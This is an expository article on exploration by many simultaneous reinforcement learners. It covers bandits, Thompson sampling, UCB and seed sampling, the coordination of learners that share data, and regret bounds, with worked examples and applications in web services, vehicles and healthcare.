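# Exploration by many simultaneous learners: coordination and safety in web services, vehicles and healthcare

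## What does it mean for many learners to explore at once?

Concurrent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies many decision-makers acting in parallel and learning from one another's results. For example, a streaming service picks a film for each subscriber, software steers each car in a fleet, and a health programme chooses a message or treatment for each patient. The outcomes inform later decisions. The decision-maker for each user, vehicle or patient is usually called a "learner" or "agent", and thousands of learners may run on one shared model. To improve, they need to explore, which means choosing an action partly to learn from its result. The theory grew out of much older work on a single learner with a handful of options, which still supplies most of the vocabulary.

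### One learner, two options

Suppose a news app shows a certain user either feed A or feed B each time they open it. A tap on a story counts as a reward of 1, and no tap counts as 0. The app never finds out what the user would have done with the other feed. This is a bandit, a learning problem in which the learner takes one action at a time and sees only that action's reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains the name with the example of a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently. In the basic version, each option has a fixed average reward, which is a simplification because users may get bored with a feed. If the app first checks the time of day or the user's location, the problem is a contextual bandit. The app then needs a rule for choosing a feed in each context, since the best feed may vary.

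*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) works through a case that fits the app well, in which one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries and another 2 times in 5. If these options are feeds A and B, showing A is exploitation, because A looks best on present data, at 0.6 taps per showing against 0.4. Showing B is exploration, which is reasonable because five showings are little evidence of B's true rate. If that rate is 0.7, an app that always shows A loses an average of 0.1 taps per opening, or 1,000 taps over 10,000 openings, and never collects the data that would reveal the loss. If B's true rate is 0.4, each showing of B loses an average of 0.2 taps.

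Regret measures the loss in both cases. It is the reward that the best action would have brought in over all rounds, minus the average reward of the actions the learner in fact took. Over T rounds:

Regret(T) = μ\* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ\* is the average reward of the best option, μ(a₁) is the average reward of the option the learner took in round 1, and so on for later rounds.

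A learner that only exploits is called "greedy", and it can get stuck. Russo and colleagues simulated one on three options with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, in ten thousand runs of a thousand rounds each. In some runs, the worst option succeeded on its first two tries. Its estimated success rate then rose above the 0.5 that the program assumed for untried options and later settled near 0.7, so the program kept choosing it. The crude remedy, called epsilon-greedy, is to pick an option at random in a small share of rounds. This wastes trials on options that are unlikely to be the best. In the tutorial's example, a third option with 400 successes in 1,000 tries has almost no chance of beating A, but random exploration tests it as often as B, about which little is known.

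Better methods track how uncertain each estimate is. One way is to use a posterior, which is the set of probabilities the learner assigns to possible environments after seeing the data. In the app, an environment is a pair of tap rates, one for each feed. If the app starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after the data above its posterior for A is tightly concentrated around 0.6, while its posterior for B still spreads from about 0.12 to 0.78.

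Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933 for a problem about clinical trials, uses the posterior to make decisions. The learner draws one environment at random from the posterior, acts as if it were true, adds the result to the data, and draws again. In this example, the app chooses A about 82 percent of the time and B about 18 percent, which are also the probabilities, given the data, that each is the better feed. These shares change as results arrive, so if B reaches 10 taps in 25 showings, its share falls to about 2 percent.

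The other main method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), treats each option as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the standard version, UCB1, which Auer and colleagues introduced in 2002. Each option's score is its average so far plus a bonus of √(3 ln t / 2n), where t is the number of the current round and n is the number of times the learner has tried that option. The learner picks the option with the highest score. Feed A scores 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Feed B scores 0.40 + 1.44 = 1.84, which is higher than any possible tap rate, so the app shows B. If B keeps earning 0.4, the app will show it roughly 110 more times before its score falls below A's, losing about 22 taps compared with showing A.

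UCB1 clearly favours options it has rarely tried, at least early on, but it still does well in the long run. Slivkins proves that its total regret grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds, whereas the bound for a learner that fixes its trials in advance and then commits grows with the two-thirds power. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are on the order of 1,000 and 10,000. In both cases, regret per round shrinks towards zero.

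Thompson sampling is random and UCB1 is not, so two programs running Thompson sampling on the same data may well make different choices, while two running UCB1 will make the same one (ties aside). This difference looks minor for a single learner.

### Actions with after-effects

A bandit model assumes that today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's problem, but in practice it often does. Russo and colleagues give the example of a customer who loves *The Godfather* after watching it and is then more likely to enjoy the sequel. The model for such cases is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (such as what the customer has seen so far), a set of actions, a rule for the reward each action yields in each state, a rule for how each action moves the process from one state to the next, a starting state and a number of steps. One run through all the steps is an episode,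 and a policy is a plan that names an action for every state.

Driving to work can also be modeled as an MDP. The state is the current junction, the action is the choice of next street, and the reward is the negative travel time. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter on a road network with 184,756 possible routes. That is too many to try individually, but a delay on one street provides information about every route that uses it. Thompson sampling uses this information and quickly converged toward the best route, while the greedy learner did not.

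Thompson sampling carries over to MDPs with little change. The learner draws a whole MDP from its posterior, works out the best policy for it and follows that policy through the episode. Exploration is different, though, because the informative result may lie many steps away, after several uninformative ones, and a learner that tests only the next step may never reach it.

### From one learner to many

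All of this assumes that the learner has time to benefit from exploring. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who has only a few minutes before friends arrive and more levers than there is time to pull. This gambler should settle for the best of the first few. Most users of most services are in the same position. Somebody who visits a shop's website six times a year will never use it enough to benefit from a search through its catalogue, and a patient may face a given choice of drug only once. Exploring for that person alone makes little sense, but it begins to make sense if what the learner finds out also helps the next thousand people.

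In *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning from Customer Interactions*, Silver, Newnham and colleagues (2013) presented the first framework for this situation. They considered a company that deals with many customers at once and wants revenue, satisfaction or loyalty, which depend on the whole sequence of contacts with each customer. If the company waits for one customer's sequence to finish before learning from it, it will meanwhile treat many other customers without using what it could already have learned from the first. They therefore had the program learn online from partial sequences, using a variant of temporal-difference learning.

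Temporal-difference learning revises its estimate of a state's long-run value after each step, using the estimate for the next state. Suppose a program estimates that a customer who has opened one email is worth £10, and that one who has gone on to visit the shop is worth £14. When a customer moves from the first state to the second, the program can raise the £10 estimate a little towards £14 before it is clear whether that customer will buy anything. The new estimate applies immediately to every other customer who has just opened one email.

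Silver and colleagues tested the method in two large simulators, one for online contact and one for email, built from a database of 300,000 customer records. These simulations are a serious test of whether the learning works at scale, but they are weaker evidence about live customers, because no database contains their reactions to an offer the company has never made.

Later work has put the setting into a standard form. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018), K learners explore one unknown MDP. Each learner starts in its own state and runs for one episode of H steps. The learners act at random times, independently of one another, so some are near the end of their episode when others have hardly begun. They start from the same prior. Every result goes into a common store as soon as it arrives and updates a shared posterior, so a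 learner about to act can use everything the learners have observed so far. In real services, results rarely arrive so quickly, and the delay between a decision and its result matters a good deal.

The yardstick is regret per learner:

Regret per learner = (1/K) × the sum over all K learners of the expected value of [R\* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

R\* is the reward the best policy would earn over the episode, and r₁ to r_H are the rewards the learner collected. The formula gives the average shortfall from the optimum. The question is how fast this average falls as K grows.

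In the news app, sharing data among users can reduce the average loss from exploration, but only if the users arrive one after another. If B is the worse feed, UCB1 needs to show it about 110 times before setting it aside, and a single user who sees all of those showings loses 22 taps. If the same showings are spread over 1,000 users whose learners share their data, the average loss is 0.022 taps per user, although most users never see B and the loss falls entirely on those who do. But if all 1,000 open the app in the same second, UCB1 computes the same two scores for everyone and shows B to all of them. Together they lose 200 taps, though about a ninth of them could have supplied the information needed. Thompson sampling would have shown B to around 180 of them.

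The choice of exploration method affects a group of learners in ways that it does not affect a single learner. Chen, Dong and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling suits groups because each learner can sample its own environment from the joint posterior, so the learners explore differently while all benefit from the pooled data. Thompson sampling has problems when trials take several steps, and Dimakopoulou and Van Roy propose seed sampling to fix them, which gives each learner a fixed random seed for interpreting the shared data.

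### What the setting leaves out

K learners exploring at once can be pictured as each working in its own copy of the same unknown world, with one notebook shared among them. The copies follow the same rules, but each learner has its own state, which only its own actions change. Papers in this field often speak of learners in a "common environment", which can mislead readers into thinking that the learners share a state as well.

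Concurrent learners have the same goal and share their data freely, unlike the learners in game theory, whose goals are opposed. Two bidders in an auction, for example, each gain from the other's mistakes and have every reason to keep their data to themselves. Coordinating concurrent learners is still hard, as *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) stresses. The obstacle is duplicated or badly planned effort.

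Concurrent learning is harder to separate from systems in which one learner's action changes another's surroundings. A car that tries a bolder merge forces the car behind it to brake. Two travel apps may recommend the last room in the same hotel. Statisticians call this interference, and the model of separate copies does not account for it. The 2025 paper gives a team of drones on a search-and-rescue mission as an example of concurrent learning. The example fits the model as long as the drones only exchange information about the terrain. It no longer fits once they can collide, or one can pick up a casualty that another was flying towards. Vehicle fleets also fit the model only in part. What a car learns at a roundabout in one city can help a car in another, but two cars on the same roundabout get in each other's way.

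Most work assumes that the copies are identical, but people differ. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead gives all the environments the same mathematical form but different hidden parameters, one set for how states change and another for rewards. For instance, two patients might respond to a drug along the same kind of curve, but one might be far more sensitive to the dose. A learner can then learn the shape of the curve from the others, but it still has to find out how sensitive its own patient is.

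### The same model in three sectors

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy name web services, autonomous vehicles and healthcare as areas where concurrent learning is likely to matter. In a recommendation service, each learner serves one user, its action is the item or list it recommends, and its reward is a click, play or purchase. A bad recommendation mostly wastes a minute of the user's time, but it can also expose them to harmful material or drive them away.

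In driving, each learner controls one vehicle, and its actions are manoeuvres or routes. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy suggest a reward that combines fuel consumption, safety and how well the trip serves its purpose. A bad trial can injure people, including pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part.

In clinical support, the learner advises on one patient. The action is a drug, a dose or a reminder to take a walk, and the reward is some measure of health, which may take months to show. Exploration may leave the patient worse off than the standard treatment would have. Slivkins notes that the original use of bandits was to design "ethical" medical trials, which would yield useful data while doing as little harm as possible to the patients.

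Regret counts both a skipped song and a collision as lost reward on the same scale, so somebody has to decide, before any learning starts, how much worse a collision is than a skipped song.

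## Why can learners that share all their data still explore badly together?

Sharing data lets each learner see what the others have found, but it does not determine which learner should try what next. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy identify three requirements for exploring efficiently as a group. Adaptivity means using new shared data at once, commitment means completing a multi-step trial, and diversity means dividing the trials among the learners.

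Adaptivity conflicts with commitment. A learner that reconsiders its plan at every step may never finish a trial, but one that always sticks to its plan may continue a trial after another learner has found the answer.

The methods they discuss have a common core. A learner forms one complete picture of the environment (a single MDP), works out the best policy for that picture and acts on it, and the result updates the shared posterior. The methods differ in how the learner forms the picture:

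| Method | How the learner forms its picture | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Once-per-episode sampling | Draws an environment from the posterior at the start and keeps it | Adaptivity |
| Thompson resampling | Draws a new environment from the latest posterior before every action | Commitment |
| Concurrent UCRL | Takes the most favourable environment that the shared data plausibly allow | Diversity |
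| Seed sampling | Combines the latest posterior with a random seed that it drew at the start and keeps | None |

UCRL extends the UCB rule from individual options to whole MDPs. Both UCRL and once-per-episode sampling work well for a single learner. Thompson resampling seems to improve on once-per-episode sampling because it lets every learner use data that arrive mid-episode.

### A chain with two ends

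Dimakopoulou and Van Roy use a chain of 100 vertices, numbered 0 to 99, to show how resampling affects commitment. Every learner starts at vertex 50 and moves one vertex left or right at each step, for at most 150 steps. A learner gains 100 points for reaching one end of the chain and loses 100 for reaching the other. Every other move loses it 1 point. The learners know all this except which end is which, and their prior gives each possibility a 50 percent chance. Once one learner reaches either end, they all know which end is good. A learner that knew this from the start would walk straight to the good end and finish with about 50 points.

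Suppose a learner uses Thompson resampling. It draws an environment in which the left end has the reward, so it moves from vertex 50 to vertex 49. No learner has reached an end yet, so the posterior is still 50–50. In the learner's next draw, the right end has the reward, so it moves back to vertex 50, having lost 2 points and learned nothing.

Each further step is another coin toss. After 150 tosses, a learner is typically about ten vertices from where it started, and the nearer end is 49 away. By a rough calculation, its chance of reaching either end in time is 1 in 10,000. Almost every learner therefore finishes 150 points down, or 200 short of the best result. More learners hardly help, because if one reaches an end, the others will probably have used most of their steps by then. In the simulations, average regret did not improve as the group grew.

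Sampling once per episode avoids the dithering because each learner draws a direction and sticks to it, so one of them soon reaches an end. But the learners heading for the bad end keep going even though the shared data already contains the answer. About half the group loses almost 150 points instead of gaining 50, so the average regret is about 100 points whether the group has ten members or ten thousand.

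Under seed sampling, each learner's seed is a single coin toss that it keeps for the whole episode. About half the learners go left and half go right, and once one of them reaches an end, those on the wrong side turn round. The limit of 150 steps leaves them enough time, since even a learner one step from the wrong end needs fewer than 100 steps to reach the other. A learner that turns round loses at most about 100 points on the detour, so in a large group the average regret is below 50. The average keeps falling as the group grows, because learners act at random times and the fastest of a thousand will reach an end sooner than the fastest of ten, while the others are still close to the start.

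Concurrent UCRL also does well on this problem. The right end is one step closer, so the most favourable environment is the one with the reward at that end, and every learner goes right. This lack of diversity is harmless because one visit to either end shows which end has the reward.

### Ten parallel chains

It becomes harmful when the learners have several things to find out. In another of Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's problems, each learner enters one of ten chains and cannot switch. Each chain takes five steps to complete, and only the last step gives a reward. The prior for each chain's reward has a mean of 0, with a variance that ranges from 101 for the first chain to 110 for the tenth. The standard deviations range only from 10.0 to 10.5, so the chains look almost alike.

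Under the UCB rule, this small difference nevertheless determines where every learner goes. The tenth chain has the highest upper bound, so every learner that starts before the first results arrive goes into it. Once enough reports have reduced the uncertainty about the tenth chain, the next learners all go into the ninth, unless the tenth has turned out to give a high reward.

Crowding together doesn't hurt the earliest learners, since every chain has the same expected reward, but it does hurt those who start later. With these priors, the best of the ten chains yields about 16 points on average, and a late starter that knows all ten rewards can expect roughly that much. One that knows only the tenth chain's reward, and has to choose between that chain and an unknown one, can expect about 4.

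In the simulations, concurrent UCRL needed 100,000 learners to match the regret per learner that seed sampling reached with 100. Thompson resampling did as well as seed sampling. Its learners choose different chains and cannot leave a chain once they enter it, so resampling after that has no effect.

UCB also sent everyone the same way in the news app. But the factor of 1,000 comes from a problem that Dimakopoulou and Van Roy designed to expose this weakness, so it doesn't show how much a real service would lose.

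### Finding the richest path

In a more complex test, 10,000 learners move through a random network of 100 junctions, each linked to about nine others. All of them start at the same junction and cross exactly ten links, collecting a reward on each. A typical reward is about 1, but about one link in 40 gives more than 50. A good path must include several of these rare links, and there are billions of possible paths.

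Concurrent UCRL ended with 49.9 percent more cumulative regret than seed sampling, and Thompson resampling with 191 percent more. The UCRL learners followed through on their plans but tended to take the same routes. The resampling learners spread out but rarely got far. For example, a learner might draw an environment with a very rich link four steps away and head towards it, then draw another in which that link was ordinary and turn to something nearer.

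Resampling matched seed sampling on the parallel chains, where UCRL failed badly, but came last here. The most important requirement therefore depends on the problem, and commitment matters more when the best rewards lie many steps away. The results are averages over hundreds of simulations, so chance is unlikely to explain them. However, the simulation drew the rewards from exactly the distribution that the learners used as their prior, and no real service starts with such an accurate prior.

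### How a fixed seed works

Seed sampling has four steps:

1. At the start, each learner draws a random seed, independently of the others, and keeps it.
2. Before each action, it combines the seed with the latest shared posterior, using a fixed formula, to get one environment.
3. It works out the best policy for that environment and takes one action.
4. The result goes into the shared store and updates the posterior for everyone.

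The formula must make the environments of many learners together follow the posterior distribution. Each learner's environment is then a fair Thompson sample, but it changes only when the data change.

If the unknown rewards have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) posterior, the formula is:

θ̂ₖ = μₜ + Dₜ zₖ

Here θ̂ₖ is learner k's list of assumed rewards, μₜ is the list of posterior means at time t, and zₖ is the seed, a list of random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. Dₜ is a matrix that gives the posterior covariance matrix when multiplied by itself. When the estimates are independent, Dₜ just contains their standard deviations.

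For example, suppose that chains A and B each give a reward only at the far end, and that learners can turn back. The prior for each reward has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The first learner's seed is +1 for A and −0.5 for B, so it uses a reward of 10 + 4 × 1 = 14 for A and 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8 for B, and sets off along A. The second learner's seed is −0.8 for A and +1.2 for B, so it uses rewards of 6.8 and 14.8 and sets off along B.

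Now suppose that other learners reach the end of A and report payments averaging 6, and that single reports vary with a standard deviation of 4. The first learner's view changes as follows:

| Reports on A | Posterior mean for A | Standard deviation | Learner's value for A | Learner's value for B | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | A |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | A |
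| 7 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 | B |

Seven disappointing reports are enough to turn this learner back, but three are not. With Thompson resampling, it would draw new numbers to replace +1 and −0.5 before every step, so it might turn back without any new report.

Because the seeds are random, the learners are likely but not certain to explore differently. Two learners on the two-ended chain will set off in the same direction half the time. The chance that ten learners all set off in the same direction is 1 in 512.

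Probabilities of moving from one state to another need a different formula, because they have to add up to 1. For each possible move, the learner draws a list of positive random numbers in advance. It adds up the first n numbers on the list, where n is the move's count in the shared data, then divides by the total for all moves. Suppose an action can lead to X or Y, each with a starting count of 1, and the learner's list begins with 0.3 and 1.2 for X and 1.5 for Y. The learner first estimates the chance of X as 0.3/1.8, or 17 percent. When any learner reports a move to X, the count for X rises to 2 and the estimate becomes 1.5/3.0, or 50 percent. As the counts grow, the random numbers average out and all the learners' estimates approach the observed frequencies.

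Dimakopoulou and Van Roy also give a version in which the learner alters the data instead. It draws an initial guess from the prior, adds its own fixed noise to every reward in the shared store, and fits its estimates to the guess and the altered rewards together. In the example above, one learner's initial guess for A might be 14 and another's 7. When a payment of 6 is reported, the first learner adds noise of +2, treats the payment as 8, and revises its estimate to 11, midway between 14 and 8. The other adds noise of −3, treats the payment as 3, and revises its estimate to 5. Each learner keeps the same noise for this report from then on. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy show that these estimates also follow the posterior.

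### Seeds for neural networks

The altered-data version is the one that scales. Methods that keep a separate entry for every state are no use when a state consists of continuous quantities such as speeds and angles. Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy (2018), in *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the table with a neural network that estimates the long-run value Q of taking action a in state s. Learner k trains its network to make this quantity small:

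Lossₖ = (1/v) × Σⱼ [rⱼ + zₖⱼ + γ × maxₐ Qₖ(sⱼ′, a) − Qₖ(sⱼ, aⱼ)]² + penaltyₖ

The sum runs over the results in the shared store. In result j, some learner took action aⱼ in state sⱼ, received reward rⱼ and arrived in state sⱼ′. Learner k's fixed noise for that result is zₖⱼ, v is its variance, and γ is a discount on future rewards. The penalty keeps the network close to the learner's own random starting point. Without the noise and the penalty, this is ordinary temporal-difference learning, the method that Silver and colleagues used for customer contacts.

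Each of the three requirements corresponds to part of the formula. The learners train on everybody's data as they arrive, and different noise and starting points make them behave differently. Because each learner's noise and starting point stay fixed, it keeps to its plan until new data justify a change. To save computing, a large group can share a limited number of networks, each with its own noise. A learner's seed is then the number of the network it uses.

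Dimakopoulou and colleagues first tested two such methods on small versions of the earlier problems, using simple linear models instead of networks. Both did almost as well as the original seed sampling on a two-ended chain with 50 vertices, and equally well on four parallel chains. This is encouraging because the original method was given everything about these problems except the rewards, while the new ones started with no useful knowledge.

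The next experiment used a pole that hangs from a cart. A learner has to swing the pole up and keep it there by pushing the cart left and right. In a version simple enough for learners to store what they learned in tables, each learner had 20 seconds and could act 50 times a second. It lost 0.01 points for every push and gained 1 for every moment the pole was upright and steady. A learner that explores only one step ahead discovers only that pushing loses points. After each group finished, the experimenters measured what it had learned by letting one more learner exploit the pooled knowledge. That learner's reward rose quickly with group size under seed sampling, but much more slowly or not at all under once-per-episode sampling, Thompson resampling and concurrent UCRL.

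The harder version needed neural networks. The cart also had to stay near the centre of its track, so only a tiny set of states gave a reward, and the learners had 30 seconds to find them. The comparison group was 100 learners that used a deep Q-network, a standard method that trains a neural network to estimate values, and took random actions 10 percent of the time. In 10 runs, these learners never saw a reward. The seeded learners quickly learned to balance the pole, and their average reward rose with the size of the group. No group used more than 30 networks, and this limit did not seem to do much harm.

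This is good evidence that seeding works with neural networks, but the baseline is weak. The deep Q-network learners had no way to commit to a long sequence of pushes, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of diversity from that of commitment. The version with tables separates them better, because each of its three rival methods lacks just one requirement.

All of these experiments are simulations with identical environments and immediate sharing. Learners using seed sampling need fast sharing to adapt to new results. If no results arrived until all the learners had finished, seed sampling would be the same as once-per-episode sampling.

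### When the environments differ

Seed sampling can do badly when the learners' environments differ. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* tests this with 60 learners on a simple task. Each learner pushes a number up or down and earns more the closer the number is to a target, which is near −4 for 20 of the learners, near −1 for another 20 and near 4 for the rest. Learners that pooled all their data did poorly, as expected, since −4 earns close to the full reward in one group and almost nothing in another. Seed sampling also did poorly, most likely for the same reason.

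The paper's remedy is to share data according to similarity. The program first takes random actions in every environment and uses the resulting data to estimate the hidden parameter that distinguishes one environment from another. It then sorts the environments into clusters. During training, each learner takes more of its data from environments that resemble its own. Learners that shared data this way learned faster and ended up with better policies than those that pooled everything, used seed sampling or kept their data to themselves. The approach also sped up learning on a pendulum in four different winds and a cart and pole under three strengths of gravity.

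There are two reasons for caution. The groups were far apart and so easy to cluster, whereas patients or viewers may vary continuously. Also, in the target task, the learners that did not share data trained on batches of 64 results, while the others used 192. The paper's reason is that learners with more data can use larger batches, but the difference in batch size may explain some of the gap.

Sharing data with similar learners does not guarantee diverse exploration. In a harder version of the task, the targets were 20 units from the start in one direction or the other, the reward was negligible until a learner came close, and pushing was penalized. Learners that shared by similarity but explored separately ended up standing still. When each learner instead drew its own random average push at the start of every episode and varied its actions around it, some drifted far to the left and others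 far to the right, and both groups found their targets. The paper presents this as a simple heuristic, but it works much like a seed because one random choice lasts for the whole episode.

In the target task, all the learners moved by the same rules and differed only in what earned them a reward. In such cases, Woo, Joshi and Chi (2026) propose in *Exploration via Exploitation* that learners pool only the record of which actions lead where, while each keeps its own rewards. The differences in reward then help the learners explore. In one of their examples, a fleet of vehicles drives in the same city to different destinations. If each vehicle takes what looks like the best route to its own destination, the fleet will cover much of the city, even if no vehicle explores on purpose.

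Woo and colleagues tested this idea on random MDPs over 1,500 episodes. Greedy learners got stuck when they were alone or in groups of four. In groups of 16 and 64 they did about as well as learners using a UCB rule, and in groups of 128 they did better, because they didn't lose reward to deliberate exploration early on. The benefit came from the variety of goals rather than the number of learners. When 64 learners had identical rewards, they followed identical policies and visited some parts of the environment much more than others.

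The greedy method relies on the learners' goals varying enough that together they try every action in every reachable state, even while their model of the environment is still wrong. It also assumes that each learner's rewards are known from the start. A car's destination is known, but a recommendation service has to find out what a new user likes, so the method suits navigation better than recommendation.

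As a fallback, Woo and colleagues offer a personalised UCB method, in which learners share their counts of past moves but calculate their own bonuses. They prove that, over many episodes, it makes full use of additional learners even if all the rewards are identical. Concurrent UCRL failed on the parallel chains, where each learner had only one episode and those that crowded into the same chain could not try another. A service that deals with the same users repeatedly, however, can recover from a wasted first round.

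If the rules of movement also differ between learners, the best single policy for all of them may need to choose actions at random. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) constructs a case in which an action takes one learner straight to a reward but leaves another where it is. Any policy that always picks the same action in that state leaves one of them stuck permanently. A policy that picks at random does better on average, because both learners eventually reach the reward. When the learners differ only in their rewards, the best single policy does not need to be random.

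### What diversity costs

De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents*, offer a way to measure what diversity adds. They use entropy, a number that is highest when a group spreads its visits evenly over all the states:

Entropy of the group = average entropy of its members + average divergence of each member from the group

Suppose two learners explore a building with 40 rooms. If each spreads its visits evenly over a different set of 20 rooms, each has an entropy of ln 20, or 3.00. The divergence between them adds ln 2, or 0.69, to their average entropy, so the group's entropy is 3.69, the maximum for 40 rooms. If the two learners behave identically, the divergence is zero, and the second learner only speeds up data collection. In small grid worlds with 43 cells, groups of two to six learners trained to maximise the group's entropy visited more cells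 than a single learner that made the same number of trips.

The advantage is less clear at a larger scale. *K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 four-legged robots and divided them among 1, 10 or 50 policies. On open ground, the single policy achieved the highest entropy, and the 50 policies, each with only about 20 robots to learn from, improved more slowly. On stairs and uneven terrain, the 50 policies covered more ground with less data. Diversity seems to be worth having fewer robots per policy when the environment is hard to explore, but not when almost any behaviour will cover it.

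Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that sharing data does not fully make up for a learner having little data of its own. They trained groups of ten neural-network learners that took turns playing and pooled all their data, then compared the individual members with a single learner that had the same total amount of data. The members did worse than the single learner in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated movement tasks.

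To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained two learners on the same data, with one generating 90 percent of it and the other 10 percent. The learner that generated 10 percent did much worse. A network apparently learns best from the consequences of its own choices, which correct its mistakes. Larger data stores did not reliably solve the problem. Letting the ten members vote on each action often did, but voting also removes the differences in behaviour that make the group explore.

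This is a warning for seed sampling with neural networks, which also trains different networks on pooled data, but it does not refute the method. Lin and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, whereas every additional car or user brings new data. They also found signs that the wider coverage of a diverse group was valuable in itself. Still, a service that gives each user one member of such a group should check how well each member performs, not only the group as a whole.

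Random differences between learners may also be too small to matter. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) examines language models that search for the answer to a question in several parallel attempts. The attempts are separate, but they tend to begin with nearly identical queries, find overlapping evidence and fail together. The paper proposes generating a larger pool of opening queries and choosing a set that differ as much as possible before any search begins. With the same amount of computing, this raised scores by five to seven points on questions that require several pieces of evidence. The score counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the gain shows that the attempts explore more widely, but the system still has to identify the right answer.

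A central controller can also assign the trials directly. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that identifies the leading option and its plausible challengers, then lets at most one learner per challenger explore in each round. The rest use the leader. If 1,000 users opened the news app at once and feed B were the only challenger, one user would see B, compared with about 180 under Thompson sampling and all 1,000 under UCB1. Far fewer people would get the feed that looks worse, but a single showing reveals very little about B's true tap rate, so the app would need many more rounds to find out whether B is better.

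## How much faster do many learners learn, and what do delays cost?

Adding learners speeds up learning, but the size of the gain depends on whether losses are counted per learner or across the group, and on how soon results come back. To compare the main theorems, let K be the number of learners, T the number of decisions each makes, and N = K × T the total number of decisions. An environment has S states and A actions, and an episode lasts H steps. The numerical examples mostly leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they give only orders of magnitude.

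### Mistakes

Guo and Brunskill (2015), in *Concurrent PAC RL*, measured learning speed by counting mistakes. A mistake is an action whose long-run value falls short of the best by more than a chosen tolerance ε. They took an existing single-learner method, optimistic in the same way as UCRL, and let K learners in identical MDPs pool their experience. With high probability, the group's total number of mistakes is at most about

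[1 / (ε(1−γ)²)] × [S²A / (ε²(1−γ)⁴) + S × A × (K − 1)]

where γ is the discount on future rewards. The first term in the second bracket gives the mistakes of one learner working alone, and the second gives what the others add. With 9 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first learner accounts for 324 billion mistakes and each further learner for only 36,000. Without sharing, every learner would need its own 324 billion. The saving is therefore roughly proportional to the number of learners until the group reaches about 9 million, after which it levels off.

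Guo and Brunskill note that such bounds are very conservative, and a real learner would need far fewer than 324 billion mistakes to master nine states. In their 10,000-step simulation of a nine-cell grid, going from one learner to ten barely raised the total number of mistakes, so each learner made about a tenth as many. But ten is a small group, and the levelling-off comes from duplicated trials, which matter most in large groups. Many learners may try the same bad action before any of them sees a result, as in the news app that 1,000 users open at once.

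The proportional gain also holds if the environments belong to a few unknown types. Each learner first explores its own environment thoroughly, the program groups environments whose estimates are compatible, and learners then share data within their group. This requires that the types differ clearly somewhere and that a learner can get from any state to any other. Learners ignore reward during the first phase, which is acceptable in a computer game but hard to justify when treating patients.

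### Regret

Regret follows a different rule, because it includes small shortfalls as well as large ones. In *Society of Agents* (2022), Chen, Dong and colleagues proved the first regret bounds for concurrent Thompson sampling. The learners sample once per episode and share their data when the episode ends. The environments are identical, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the regret is an average over environments drawn from the prior. The bounds are:

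Regret per learner ≈ H × S × √(A × T / K)

Total regret ≈ H × S × √(A × T × K)

The square root comes from statistics. Four times as much data halves the error of an average, so a group that collects K times as much data has errors √K times smaller. If a single learner's regret is 100 points, the bounds scale as follows:

| Learners | Regret per learner | Total regret | Total if nobody shares |
|---|---|---|---|
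| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With a hundred times as many learners, each learner's regret falls to a tenth, but total regret rises tenfold. Every user is better off in the larger group, but a regulator who adds up losses across the whole service will find a higher total.

No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Chen, Dong and colleagues point out that a group is equivalent to one learner that makes all N decisions but can change its policy only after every K episodes. Such a learner cannot do better than one that can change its policy after every episode, whose worst-case regret also grows with the square root of N.

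The worst case, however, depends on the size of the gap between the options. Over a million decisions between two options, regret is highest when the gap is roughly 0.001 per decision. Learners soon notice a much larger gap, and a much smaller one adds little regret. If the gap stays fixed as the group grows, the total regret of the best methods grows only with the logarithm of N, provided results arrive at once. Going from 10,000 decisions to a million then raises the total by about half. The tenfold rise in the worst case therefore comes more from many tiny losses than from repeated serious ones.

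The square-root rate is also compatible with Guo and Brunskill's proportional gain. Woo and colleagues note that when regret per learner falls as 1/√K, each of the K learners needs 1/K as many episodes as a lone learner to reach a given average regret, so a hundred learners need a hundredth of the time.

### Where the gain runs out

The gain from adding learners is limited, because no learner has any data in the first episode. The theorem of Chen, Dong and colleagues for general priors applies only while K is at most about S² × A × T, and at that limit its bound on regret per learner equals H, the most that a learner can lose in one episode. With only one episode, the bound is never below H for any permitted K, so it guarantees nothing. This is consistent with the two-ended chain, where learners that sampled once per episode gained nothing from being in a larger group.

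Regret per learner has a similar floor in Woo and colleagues' personalised UCB method. The main part shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, but another part, S × A × H², is fixed. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, the main part is 200,000 points for one learner and 4,000 for each of 2,500 learners. The fixed part is also 4,000, so a larger group brings little further benefit.

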